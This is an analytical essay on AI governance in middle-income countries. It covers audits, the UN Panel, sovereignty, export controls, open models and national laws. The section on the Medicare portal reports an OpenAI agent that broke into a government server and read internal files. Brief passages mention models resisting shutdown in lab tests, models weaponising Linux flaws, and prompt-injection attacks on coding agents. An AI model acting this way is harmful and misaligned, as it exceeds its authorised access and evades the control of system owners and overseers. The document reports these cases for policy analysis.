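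The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so outsiders cannot check these findings or learn whether anyone acted on them. Eticas did publish its 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system predicted would die, 67.9% of the men and 39.3% of the women died. The system also missed a larger share of deaths among younger women. One hospital cannot represent the 40 centres that used the system, but its managers could act on these results.

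Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of audits more to a lack of money than to a lack of skills. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, but less than 0.5 percent of that (under about $21 million) goes to oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, supported by a German development programme, suggest that this is feasible. Project teams shared their code and data, and many of the problems were cheap to fix early. But the condition would also have to require publication, because the report of the child-welfare audit disappeared even though an international funder had prompted the audit.

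### Present harms and severe risks

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also criticise the new government AI safety institutes, which they say study frontier models and ignore systems already in use. They wrongly credit the institutes' network with producing the International AI Safety Report, but this mistake has little effect on their argument.

The criticism fits the UN Panel less well. Much of its report concerns present harm. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also says evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. Yet its list of evidence gaps does not mention the missing audits of public systems. The Panel is allowed only to summarise existing research, so if governments keep audits secret, it will have little to say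 about the systems that score their citizens.

A country can face severe risks from advanced AI even if it builds none, which is the case for attending to them. The Panel describes a test in which a frontier model turned publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into working attacks. Developers have given only selected organisations access to their most capable models of this kind, and those organisations use them to find and repair weaknesses. A hospital in Lima that runs Linux is unlikely to be among them, but it would be exposed if criminals obtained a similar model.

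A ministry that builds a narrow AI system or adapts an open model can avoid a foreign chatbot's bad medical advice, but this does not prevent a cyberattack from abroad. According to Xinhua, the Panel's November brief says countries can "sidestep many AI risks" with these approaches, which is too optimistic.

The evidence is weaker for other severe risks. Reports of models violating instructions in order to avoid being shut down come mainly from laboratory settings. The Panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Yoshua Bengio said in the United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This uncertainty justifies precautions, but it does not show how much a government with urgent problems in its clinics should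 spend on them.

Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Goldberg in an interview in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that frontier risks are important, but that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier." They can appear, he said, wherever people deploy a system without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

The two kinds also overlap more than the dispute suggests. One of the thirteen projects that Eticas assessed uses a language model to give farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The team had carefully checked the quality of the answers but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. The Panel cites tests in which such attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. An advice service is less dangerous than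 an agent that can run commands, but both can inherit the weakness from the general-purpose models they are built on.

Governments can divide the work of examining AI systems according to who has access. A finance or welfare ministry already holds the records of its own systems and can require audits in its contracts without help from the United States or China. Hardly any middle-income country can examine a frontier model without help from other governments or an international body. Governments can fund audits of their own systems without waiting for progress on examining frontier models.

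### McNeil's objection

McNeil (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, questioning whether countries should be adopting so much AI at all. He accepts that the Panel describes the concentration of AI in a few companies more directly than earlier UN documents did, but objects that it also promotes the rapid spread of AI, especially in the Global South, and looks to private investment to pay for it. A country may build its own data centres through its own firms and still depend on NVIDIA chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models, in which case it has more AI but not much more control over it.

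The report's text does not support the word "rapid". The Panel warns that "rapid, unchecked deployment" carries considerable risks and sees a need for guardrails against unplanned use of general-purpose chatbots in clinical work. It also presents evidence that would make a buyer hesitate, including the Turkish experiment and the Danish employment data.

McNeil is more convincing when he says that the Panel treats adoption as the normal course. Its account of how AI reaches the economy lists cost, uncertainty and "resistance to change" as barriers. A teachers' union that opposes a chatbot because pupils learn less with it would count as a barrier, although the union might be right. The Panel says little about how a government should decide not to use AI in a particular service.

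The criticism about private investment is partly fair. The Panel's list of efforts to close the gap includes reliable energy and data-centre sites to attract investors, credits for computing power, and preferential access to companies' models. These would help local developers but could also tie them to the supplier. The Panel says wider access to computing power would reduce dependence "while opening new markets for suppliers". It raises competition law only as a subject for further study. But it also discusses open-weight models, regional safety institutes and coalitions that pool their resources, all of which could give importing countries more control.

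McNeil wrongly presents a global AI fund as the Panel's answer to dependence. The idea is from Guterres, and the Panel says only that such financing "may help". McNeil's warning about the fund is sensible, since a fund that depends on technology companies for money, models and training could strengthen the suppliers it was meant to balance.

McNeil also criticises the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Bengio told the United Nations briefing that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. But McNeil is right that a panel can favour some policies without recommending any, by choosing which options to describe. A fuller report could compare the evidence on subsidies for computing power, competition law and public ownership without recommending any of them.

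The November brief answers some of his objection by presenting open-weight and task-specific models as a way to achieve "sovereign AI". A ministry that runs an open model on its own machines is less exposed than one that buys access monthly, because the developer cannot switch the model off. But the brief also suggests renting computing power, and a ministry that rents it from a large American cloud company still depends on a foreign supplier.

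## National sovereignty and shared safety rules

Governments use the word "sovereignty" for at least five things, so one official might describe an open model on rented American servers as "sovereign AI" while another might call it dependence. Shared safety rules would weaken some of these kinds of sovereignty and strengthen others.

### Five senses of AI sovereignty

A government is free to regulate AI if it can pass and enforce its own rules without a foreign state or company preventing it. President Lula of Brazil claimed this freedom at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that failing to regulate AI and large technology companies would be an "unforgivable historic omission" (translated from La Gaceta's Spanish text). At a G7 meeting in France that June, he had linked digital sovereignty to countries' ability to choose their own technological path, according to Inversor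 Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

A country controls its compute and data when its own law and managers govern the machines and records it depends on. In June 2021 Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, told his government to move state data from foreign servers to a new national data centre, in the name of "digital sovereignty". A Chinese loan paid for the centre and Huawei supplied the equipment. Senegal could now decide where to keep its data, but it still needed a foreign company for the machines. Dieng, the Senegalese member of the UN Panel, has a different complaint about data sovereignty. She told RFI that large companies profit from Africans' data without paying for it.

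Cultural and linguistic self-determination is about what a model can do and whose values it reflects. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that India was building its own large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, "considering our diversity". Ownership matters less here than it does for data, because either a foreign or an Indian developer could in principle serve Tamil speakers well or neglect them.

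Freedom from outside interference means that foreign states and companies do not coerce a government, manipulate its voters or break into its computers. Lula told the General Assembly that Brazil "does not fit in anyone's backyard" and that countries had to choose between "sovereignty or subordination" (full text in Veja, *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*). He was talking about great-power politics in general, not AI. But Brazil was about to hold an election, and he also promised to fight democracy's enemies at home and abroad (Holanda and Strickland, 2026, *Na ONU, Lula defende soberania e manda outros recados a Trump*).

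Finally, a government may want the power to refuse an imported system or switch it off. Mottley said at Bridgetown that it must be "a condition of the sale" that she can tell a supplier "that's it. No more", according to allAfrica. At the same summit, she used sovereignty in another sense when she called for countries to protect their sovereignty by developing AI locally, TechCentral.ie reported. Barbados is much less likely to build an AI industry than to obtain the power to switch off an imported system.

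A government can gain one kind of sovereignty and lose another. If it requires hospitals to keep all their records on domestic servers, it gains control of the data, but the hospitals may have to use a model that is worse at the local language.

### How shared rules can reduce a state's control

The case for a conflict starts from the fact that a binding rule removes options. Safety researchers and diplomats have proposed several kinds of rule that would do so:

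- Under a common test with a binding pass mark, Peru would have to keep out a model that failed, even if it was the only affordable one that worked in Quechua.
- Under an inspection agreement, foreign experts could enter a data centre and might learn about its customers or about military work.
- Under a limit on training compute, a country could not train a model above a certain size, whatever its parliament wanted.

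International lawyers have long replied that a state that accepts a limit is using its freedom, much as a person does when signing a contract. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held, in a case about the steamship *Wimbledon*, that the right to enter into international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty.

This reply works best when a state helped to write the rule and could realistically refuse it. A middle-income country may meet neither condition, as with those that might join the Council of Europe's AI convention on terms that others negotiated. Limits on compute also raise a fairness problem, because they could preserve the lead of countries that already have the largest models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory.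 It could make the same complaint about an AI treaty that let American and Chinese companies keep models that nobody else was allowed to build.

But under a limit that applied to everyone, the United States and China would give up far more than Peru, which has no prospect of paying for a frontier training run. Peru would mainly lose the chance to join a coalition that builds a frontier model. Its government might accept that loss if the limit also protected Peruvian hospitals from attacks by more capable models. The United States has the most to lose from shared limits, which helps explain why it appealed to sovereignty when it voted against the Panel's members.

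### How shared testing can increase it

The opposite argument is that a government's legal right to ban a chatbot is of little use if it cannot tell whether the chatbot is dangerous. Most governments cannot produce that evidence themselves, and much of the work, such as checking whether a model helps users write malicious software, would be the same for every government. If governments share the results, each can make a better decision than it could alone.

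However, evidence of a fault does not give a government control unless it also has an alternative supplier or enough leverage to make the developer fix the fault. The government may also replace dependence on a Californian developer with dependence on a British testing institute, whose staff have little reason to study mobile-money fraud in Swahili. Shared testing gives an importing country more control only if the country can see how the testers worked, add its own questions and decide how to respond to the results.

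The two arguments are compatible because the claim that cooperation conflicts with sovereignty concerns shared decisions, while the claim that cooperation supports sovereignty concerns shared evidence. A government can read another country's test results and still approve the model. Sharing evidence is enough for many everyday uses, but not when one country's choice endangers others, for example if a state lets a company sell hacking agents to anyone who pays. Its neighbours would then want a rule that binds that state, and publishing more evidence would not remove the conflict between such a rule and the state's freedom to regulate.

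| Sense of sovereignty | How shared rules could reduce it | How shared testing could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to regulate | A binding pass mark overrides a national choice | Regulators get evidence they need to enforce their own rules |
| Control of compute and data | Inspections and compute limits restrict what a country does with its machines | Hardly at all, since test results supply no chips |
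| Cultural and linguistic self-determination | A single test may impose foreign norms | Native speakers can reveal faults, if they help to write the tests |
| Freedom from outside interference | Foreign inspectors may learn secrets | Governments hear of weaknesses and intrusions sooner |
| Power to refuse or switch off | A trade agreement could oblige members to admit approved systems | Officials have better grounds for deciding when to use the power |

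The argument that shared safety rules conflict with national sovereignty is strongest for compute, while the argument that they support it is strongest for the power to refuse. Ministers who say that AI safety rules threaten "sovereignty" should therefore say which kind of sovereignty they mean.

### Mottley's cut-off right

A customer that uses a model over the internet can usually stop at once by cancelling the digital keys that connect its software to the developer's servers. Mottley's condition of sale matters more after that, because a contract can free the buyer from further payments and require the supplier to return or delete data and stop any agent that still holds passwords to the buyer's systems.

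Mottley also wants an emergency "kill switch", which goes beyond ending her government's own purchases. If a private bank in Bridgetown had bought the model, the government would need a law that let it order the bank to stop using it. To cut off everyone in Barbados, the government would also need the company to block Barbadian accounts, and some users could get around the block by connecting through another country.

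An off switch is also useless if officials dare not press it. Suppose a tax office receives a warning that intruders have taken over its AI system. Shutting the system down would cost $2 million in lost work, and leaving a compromised system running would cost $50 million. If *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, shutting down is cheaper on average when

50*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.04.

In this invented example, the office should therefore act if the chance is above 4%. If its staff have rehearsed a paper procedure that cuts the cost of an outage to $500,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Shared testing and incident reports can improve the estimate of *p*, but only local preparation can reduce the cost of an outage.

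Mottley's clause has two gaps. It does not stop a supplier, or the supplier's government, from ending the service first. A small state that has built its customs system on a foreign model may need a guaranteed notice period even more than an off switch. The clause also covers only what the country has bought, but an AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank could belong to a company with no customers in Barbados.

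Joint action could help with the first gap. A developer might ignore Barbados but would find it harder to ignore a standard contract that all the Caribbean governments used, especially since the clause would not require it to change the model for anyone else. Each government would lose the freedom to accept a cheaper deal without the clause, but would gain a power it probably could not get alone.

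### The OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia had not bought the agent, so no condition of sale could have applied. OpenAI was running it internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and got the server to follow instructions sent through its public page without a password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

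The breach did little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported OpenAI's statement that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. How the government found out is more worrying. The table uses emails and messages that the government later released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in order.

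| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, sees the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
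| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. The Australian government then took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office.

Australia is a rich country with a signals intelligence agency and an AI safety institute, but it did not notice the intrusion before OpenAI's email arrived. A poorer state would have known just as little. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's message. More spending on detection might help, but the case gives little reason to think a middle-income government could rely on it.

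Australia's resources made more difference afterwards. Its own specialists tested the weakness, and the signals agency helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team. Staff also checked the server's logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. A ministry in Accra with no such specialists would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. If the ministry deleted its logs after 60 days, even outside experts could not have checked that account, because the logs would have been gone before the notice arrived. Keeping logs for a year is a cheap precaution that any government could take without waiting for an agreement.

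Australia could also make demands. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government had conveyed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise in person. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A parliamentary committee in Ghana could send the same invitation, but the company would have less to lose by refusing.

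Other countries may benefit from some of what Australia won. Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. The company told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. But its promise is voluntary, and a small country has no easy way to enforce it if the company abandons it.

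OpenAI says it would support mandatory disclosure, which Australia is considering. An international version could set one deadline for every developer and give each government a contact office that is always staffed. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer a precedent in public health. They require each country to keep an office that others can reach at any hour and to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. For AI incidents, governments without their own testers would also need a team they could call on to check a company's account.

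Such a rule would take very little sovereignty from an importing state, because the main duty would fall on the developer. Governments also like to control bad news, however, and a duty to publish would take away that discretion. During the response to the breach, the head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Publication would also warn other countries that run similar portals, which is a good reason to accept the duty once the weakness has been fixed.

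### American licences for AI chips

Brazil faces a deliberate decision by another government, whereas the Medicare case involved a company that lost control of its own agent. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, all middle-income countries except Singapore. The rule also covers equipment made outside the United States with American technology.

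The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms the main points of the Brazilian news reports. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in which chips end up with companies, particularly Chinese ones, that American law bars from buying them. The official summary gives no evidence about any of the five countries. The rule does not ban sales to Brazil. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), US officials decide case by case and will consider how far Brazil cooperates with them and how well it enforces its own export controls.

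Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, need no licence if the exporter sends monthly reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep equipping data centres in Brazil while a Brazilian competitor waits for a licence. A Brazilian software association said in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) that this could create unequal competition, and the government has set up a task force to study the effects. Brazil could end up with more AI data centres but less control over them. It would still be free to regulate them, so freedom to regulate and control of compute need separate terms.

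Another part of the rule applies worldwide and requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under American restrictions. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 NVIDIA H100 chips would reach this limit, based on the company's published figures. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need new permission if their owner starts serving such a customer.

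American lawyers see room for a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill that would have given it wider powers. Foreign governments and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

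The case weakens one version of the conflict argument, that a country protects its control of compute by staying out of international agreements, because Brazil signed none and still lost some control. The support argument is not much stronger, because a shared test of AI models would not get a Brazilian company a licence.

If Brazil and the United States agreed on a way to verify that chips stay in Brazilian data centres and serve permitted customers, an export licence could depend on evidence instead of an American official's judgement. Brazil would have to admit inspectors or let devices report where the chips are. This would also reduce its control of compute, but on terms it had helped to write. The United States has little reason to offer such terms while it can set its own.

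### Open-weight models as a route to autonomy

A foreign government can block a shipment of chips but can't easily take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed an American export control on the weights of advanced models. The United States had introduced the control in January 2025 but never enforced it. Many importing governments hope that open models will free them from foreign suppliers, and in his Paris speech Modi called for "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency".

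Open models give a ministry control over its data, the model's language and when the model is switched off, but not over compute. A small model runs on ordinary machines, but a large one that serves millions of people needs many advanced chips, for which a Brazilian company now needs a licence. Countries could share the machines. Dieng favours this kind of practical cooperation across Africa and is impatient with "political slogans about sovereignty".

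The ministry also takes over work that the developer of a hosted model would normally do, such as watching for misuse and fixing weak safeguards. If the ministry has nobody who can test the model, it controls the file without knowing how the model will behave.

Shared testing is especially useful for open models because a downloaded model file does not change. A developer can alter a hosted model at any time, so earlier test results may no longer apply. If Kenyan testers examine an open model in Swahili, officials in Tanzania can rely on the results as long as they run the same file with the same settings. If they adapted the model, they would need to test it again, but they could reuse the Kenyan questions.

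Open models also create the hardest conflict with shared rules. Governments may one day agree to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that could help criminals attack hospitals or make biological weapons. Such a rule would help protect a hospital in Lima, but it could also deprive Peru's health ministry of the only models that no supplier can withdraw.

A narrow limit would ease the conflict. Translating leaflets or sorting patients by need does not require a model that can plan a cyberattack, so a ban based on tests for severe dangers could still allow most of the useful open models. Much would depend on where governments set the threshold. A low threshold would benefit developers that sell closed models by removing free competitors, so importing countries have good reason to want to help set it.

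## National laws, regional standards and safety institutes

If governments set an international limit on dangerous models, each country will need a law to enforce it and a way to check whether a model complies. A country that hosts no frontier developer can copy a foreign rule, adapt one, recognise another state's test results, or test models itself. Each approach has drawbacks, and most middle-income countries will probably need to combine several.

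### Four ways to meet a shared standard

Copying another jurisdiction's law is the easiest approach to start. A parliament could adopt the European Union's presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Systemic risk means the potential for serious harm across a whole sector or society. But the European rule depends on an AI Office that can demand information from developers and fine them, and copying the text does not create such an office. A copied law may also lack domestic support. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed a government text closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

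A country that adapts a foreign rule can fit it to its own courts, languages and problems, but this takes longer than copying it and gives lobbyists more chances to weaken the text. National versions also end up different. South Korea set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, ten times the European figure, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced and how dangerous it is. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is therefore presumed risky in Europe but falls outside the Korean class.

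Governments already recognise foreign test results for products such as medicines and electrical goods, so they do not have to build a laboratory for each. This is difficult for AI models because hardly anyone has said what counts as a pass. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the official texts that call for safety testing name the test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. There may also be no results to recognise, because the UK AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. A Ghanaian law that accepted British results would therefore depend on a voluntary arrangement between the UK government and a few firms.

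A government has the most control over what AI tests examine when it runs them itself. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of a national AI safety institute at $10 million, with a staff of a few dozen. If that budget is annual, the oversight money in Brazil's national AI plan, which runs until 2028, would pay for one such institute for about two years. A government can instead hire outsiders, as the EU's AI Office has done with METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. But independent evaluators report that developers give them uneven access and often only days to do the work. A public institute would face the same difficulty unless a law gave it a right of access.

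### Six texts and what they ask of general-purpose models

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Text | In force? | What it asks of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | No, the lower house has not voted | Providers would have to assess risks and report serious incidents |
| India, AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Published, but not binding | Recommends testing whether people can stop a system, and human approval for critical actions |
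| Viet Nam, AI law | Yes, since March 2026 | Applies mainly through the systems that companies build on them |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | Yes, since January 2026 | Applies mainly through uses, with labels for AI-generated content |
| African Union, continental strategy (2024) | Adopted, but not binding | No duties on developers |
| ASEAN guides (2024 and 2025) | Published, but voluntary | Recommends testing and incident reporting |

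The two laws in force are those of Viet Nam and Kazakhstan, which get much less attention in debates about AI governance than Brazil or India. Viet Nam's National Assembly passed its law in December 2025. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Kazakhstan's law, which its president signed in November 2025, also sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, such as social scoring.

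Both laws borrow the European idea of grading AI systems by risk. This suits a hospital tool or a credit-scoring system, because an official can see what the system is for. Grading is harder for a chatbot that can do either job and many others, because the risk depends on how each customer uses it. The regulator can act against a Vietnamese company that builds a medical service on a foreign model, but that company may not know how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in the developer's tests.

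### Brazil's bill after two years in the lower house

Brazil's AI bill is the most developed example of adapting a foreign law. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes the bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act, but a Senate committee incorporated 85 amendments before the vote. Artists campaigned for clear copyright rules, and the Senate's text requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used and to pay the owners.

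Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that the senator in charge of the bill's text removed protections for workers and provisions on mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. According to the newspaper Brasil de Fato, he also dropped two provisions on information integrity at the opposition's request. One would have placed a duty on developers before they released a system commercially.

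Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill unanimously on 10 December 2024. Hugo Motta, president of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, agreed a timetable that would have brought a final vote on 27 May 2026. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a note by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the missed date to political deadlock, disputes over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. In June, Motta said the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The talks matter because any change by the deputies sends the bill back to the Senate.

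As of 5 November 2026, the Chamber of Deputies' record for Brazil's AI bill listed no opinion from the deputy in charge and no date for a vote, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Most of the Senate's text would take effect 730 days after publication, and developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. If the law had been published on 1 January 2027, companies would have had until 31 December 2028 to comply with most of it.

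The bill would require providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, among other duties. It leaves the reporting deadline to sectoral authorities, which have not yet set one. A companion bill from the government, which reached the Chamber in December 2025, would make the data protection authority (ANPD) the regulator for everything that other agencies do not cover. The ANPD could then issue binding rules on incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance*.

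Brazilian regulators have issued their own AI rules without waiting for either bill. Since 26 August 2026, medical rules have barred AI systems from telling patients their diagnosis directly, and doctors must make the final decision. Telecommunications companies that use AI must follow eight principles, including reliability and non-discrimination. Courts must report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. These rules are enforceable because each regulator already has authority over the doctors, companies or judges involved. They do not require developers in California to change their models or hand over test results.

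The ANPD is also learning to supervise AI by watching companies test it. Its first "sandbox", or supervised trial, has three participants. One of them, Prevvine, builds a medical tool on customised language models and has health professionals assess it. The authority's staff will learn something about testing applications from the participants' work, but little about examining a frontier model.

### India's guidelines and its safety institute

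India has so far preferred guidelines to a general AI law. The guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own and propose a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out penalties. This approach may encourage honest reports from Indian firms that would otherwise fear a fine, but a foreign developer that conceals an incident would also face no penalty.

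Some reporting is compulsory through older channels. India's computer emergency response team requires organisations to report AI-assisted attacks within six hours. Under Indian rules from 2026, an online platform loses its legal protection for what users post if it fails to act on certain AI-generated material. Neither duty applies to the company that built the model.

India's national AI safety institute, which the government announced in January 2025, works through universities and other research partners. It has no enforcement powers, but the government could give it more influence by making some of its tests a condition of public contracts.

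### The African Union and ASEAN texts

The African Union's executive council, which represents 55 countries, endorsed its AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could become the basis for a binding regional instrument. The strategy groups risks by the harm they could do to African societies. "System-level" risks include bias and misuse of personal data, while "structural" risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. A government could use these categories to decide which systems to examine first, but they do not specify which tests a developer should run or which results it should disclose.

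National legislation in Africa is at an early stage. Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. A bill that the Robotics Society of Kenya drafted in 2023 would have licensed the technology, and critics said it was too narrow and lacked effective enforcement. A separate, much more ambitious Kenyan bill from 2026 would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and let a regulator accredit auditors, but it is still in committee.

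The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and added one on generative AI in 2025. Both draw heavily on frameworks that Singapore wrote for its own companies, so the other members are adapting a neighbour's rules instead of Europe's. That may help, since Singapore's officials know the region. But Singapore is far richer than most ASEAN members and can pay for the testing tools its frameworks rely on.

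A regional text is most useful to small states if it saves them from writing their own. Laos or Togo could adopt its region's common form for incident reports, and companies could then use one format across that region. The African strategy and the ASEAN guides leave the drafting to national governments.

### What the study of twenty jurisdictions found

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows that binding rules are uncommon. Schwab and colleagues examined the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The World Bank classifies six of them as middle-income.

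Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks particular to such models. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that qualified. From these they took every provision in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models and checking claims about them
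- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They recorded who had to act and whether the provision was binding. Where a full search of a country's texts found nothing in one of the areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were binding and in force. The European Union had 26 of them and Brazil 18. The six middle-income countries differ widely:

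| Country | What the study found | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rules for courts, elections and crime, plus the pending general bill | 18 |
| India | Nine texts on platforms, cybersecurity, banking and national policy | 1 |
| Kenya | A strategy, a code of practice and a bill, which together touch all four areas | None |
| Nigeria | One bill | None |
| Peru | A criminal law, with nothing in the other three areas | Some |
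| South Africa | Nothing, after the government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026 | None |

Of 136 provisions on testing and checking, 90 provide for self-assessment by the company and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Six are binding. According to the abstract, only the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers, but the detailed findings also list an article of South Korea's AI law. Either way, no middle-income country in the sample imposes such a duty.

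Rules on incident reporting are even weaker. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample currently has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. For example, the Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal from an email that OpenAI sent voluntarily.

Leicht advises middle powers to govern how people use AI and leave its development alone. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these jurisdictions already do. The jurisdictions' rules fall mainly on banks, platforms, public agencies and other users of AI, and four in five of the responsible institutions existed before they had a role in AI. Relying on existing institutions is quick because, for example, a bank supervisor can write to the banks it already oversees. But a duty designed for fraud or data breaches may not apply when a model fails in some other way, even if the consequences are serious.

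The study's method favours the European Union. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU unsurprisingly covers them most fully. A country that had focused on data centres' water use would look inactive. South Africa's row is empty because it had no rules aimed at general-purpose AI, but its ordinary data protection law still applies to a hospital that uses a chatbot.

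The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it deliberately, partly based on which languages they could read. It leaves out Viet Nam and Kazakhstan, so it cannot show that developing countries in general lack binding AI laws.

Whether a rule is legally binding can also be a poor guide to its effect. A Japanese expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, companies at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial sites there now identify themselves as AI. Middle-income governments may be able to achieve more with guidance than a count of binding provisions suggests, especially when the agency that issues it also buys the product or licenses the seller.

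### The international network of institutes

The government bodies that test advanced AI cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name about a year later. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted eleven members in 2026, of which only Kenya and Singapore were from the Global South.

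Kenya was the only middle-income country among the network's founders. Schwab and colleagues list no Kenyan institute among the evaluation bodies they found, but they recorded only bodies named in an official text. India has an institute but, by Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count, is not in the network. An importing country can therefore infer little from membership about whether its neighbour has people who can test a model.

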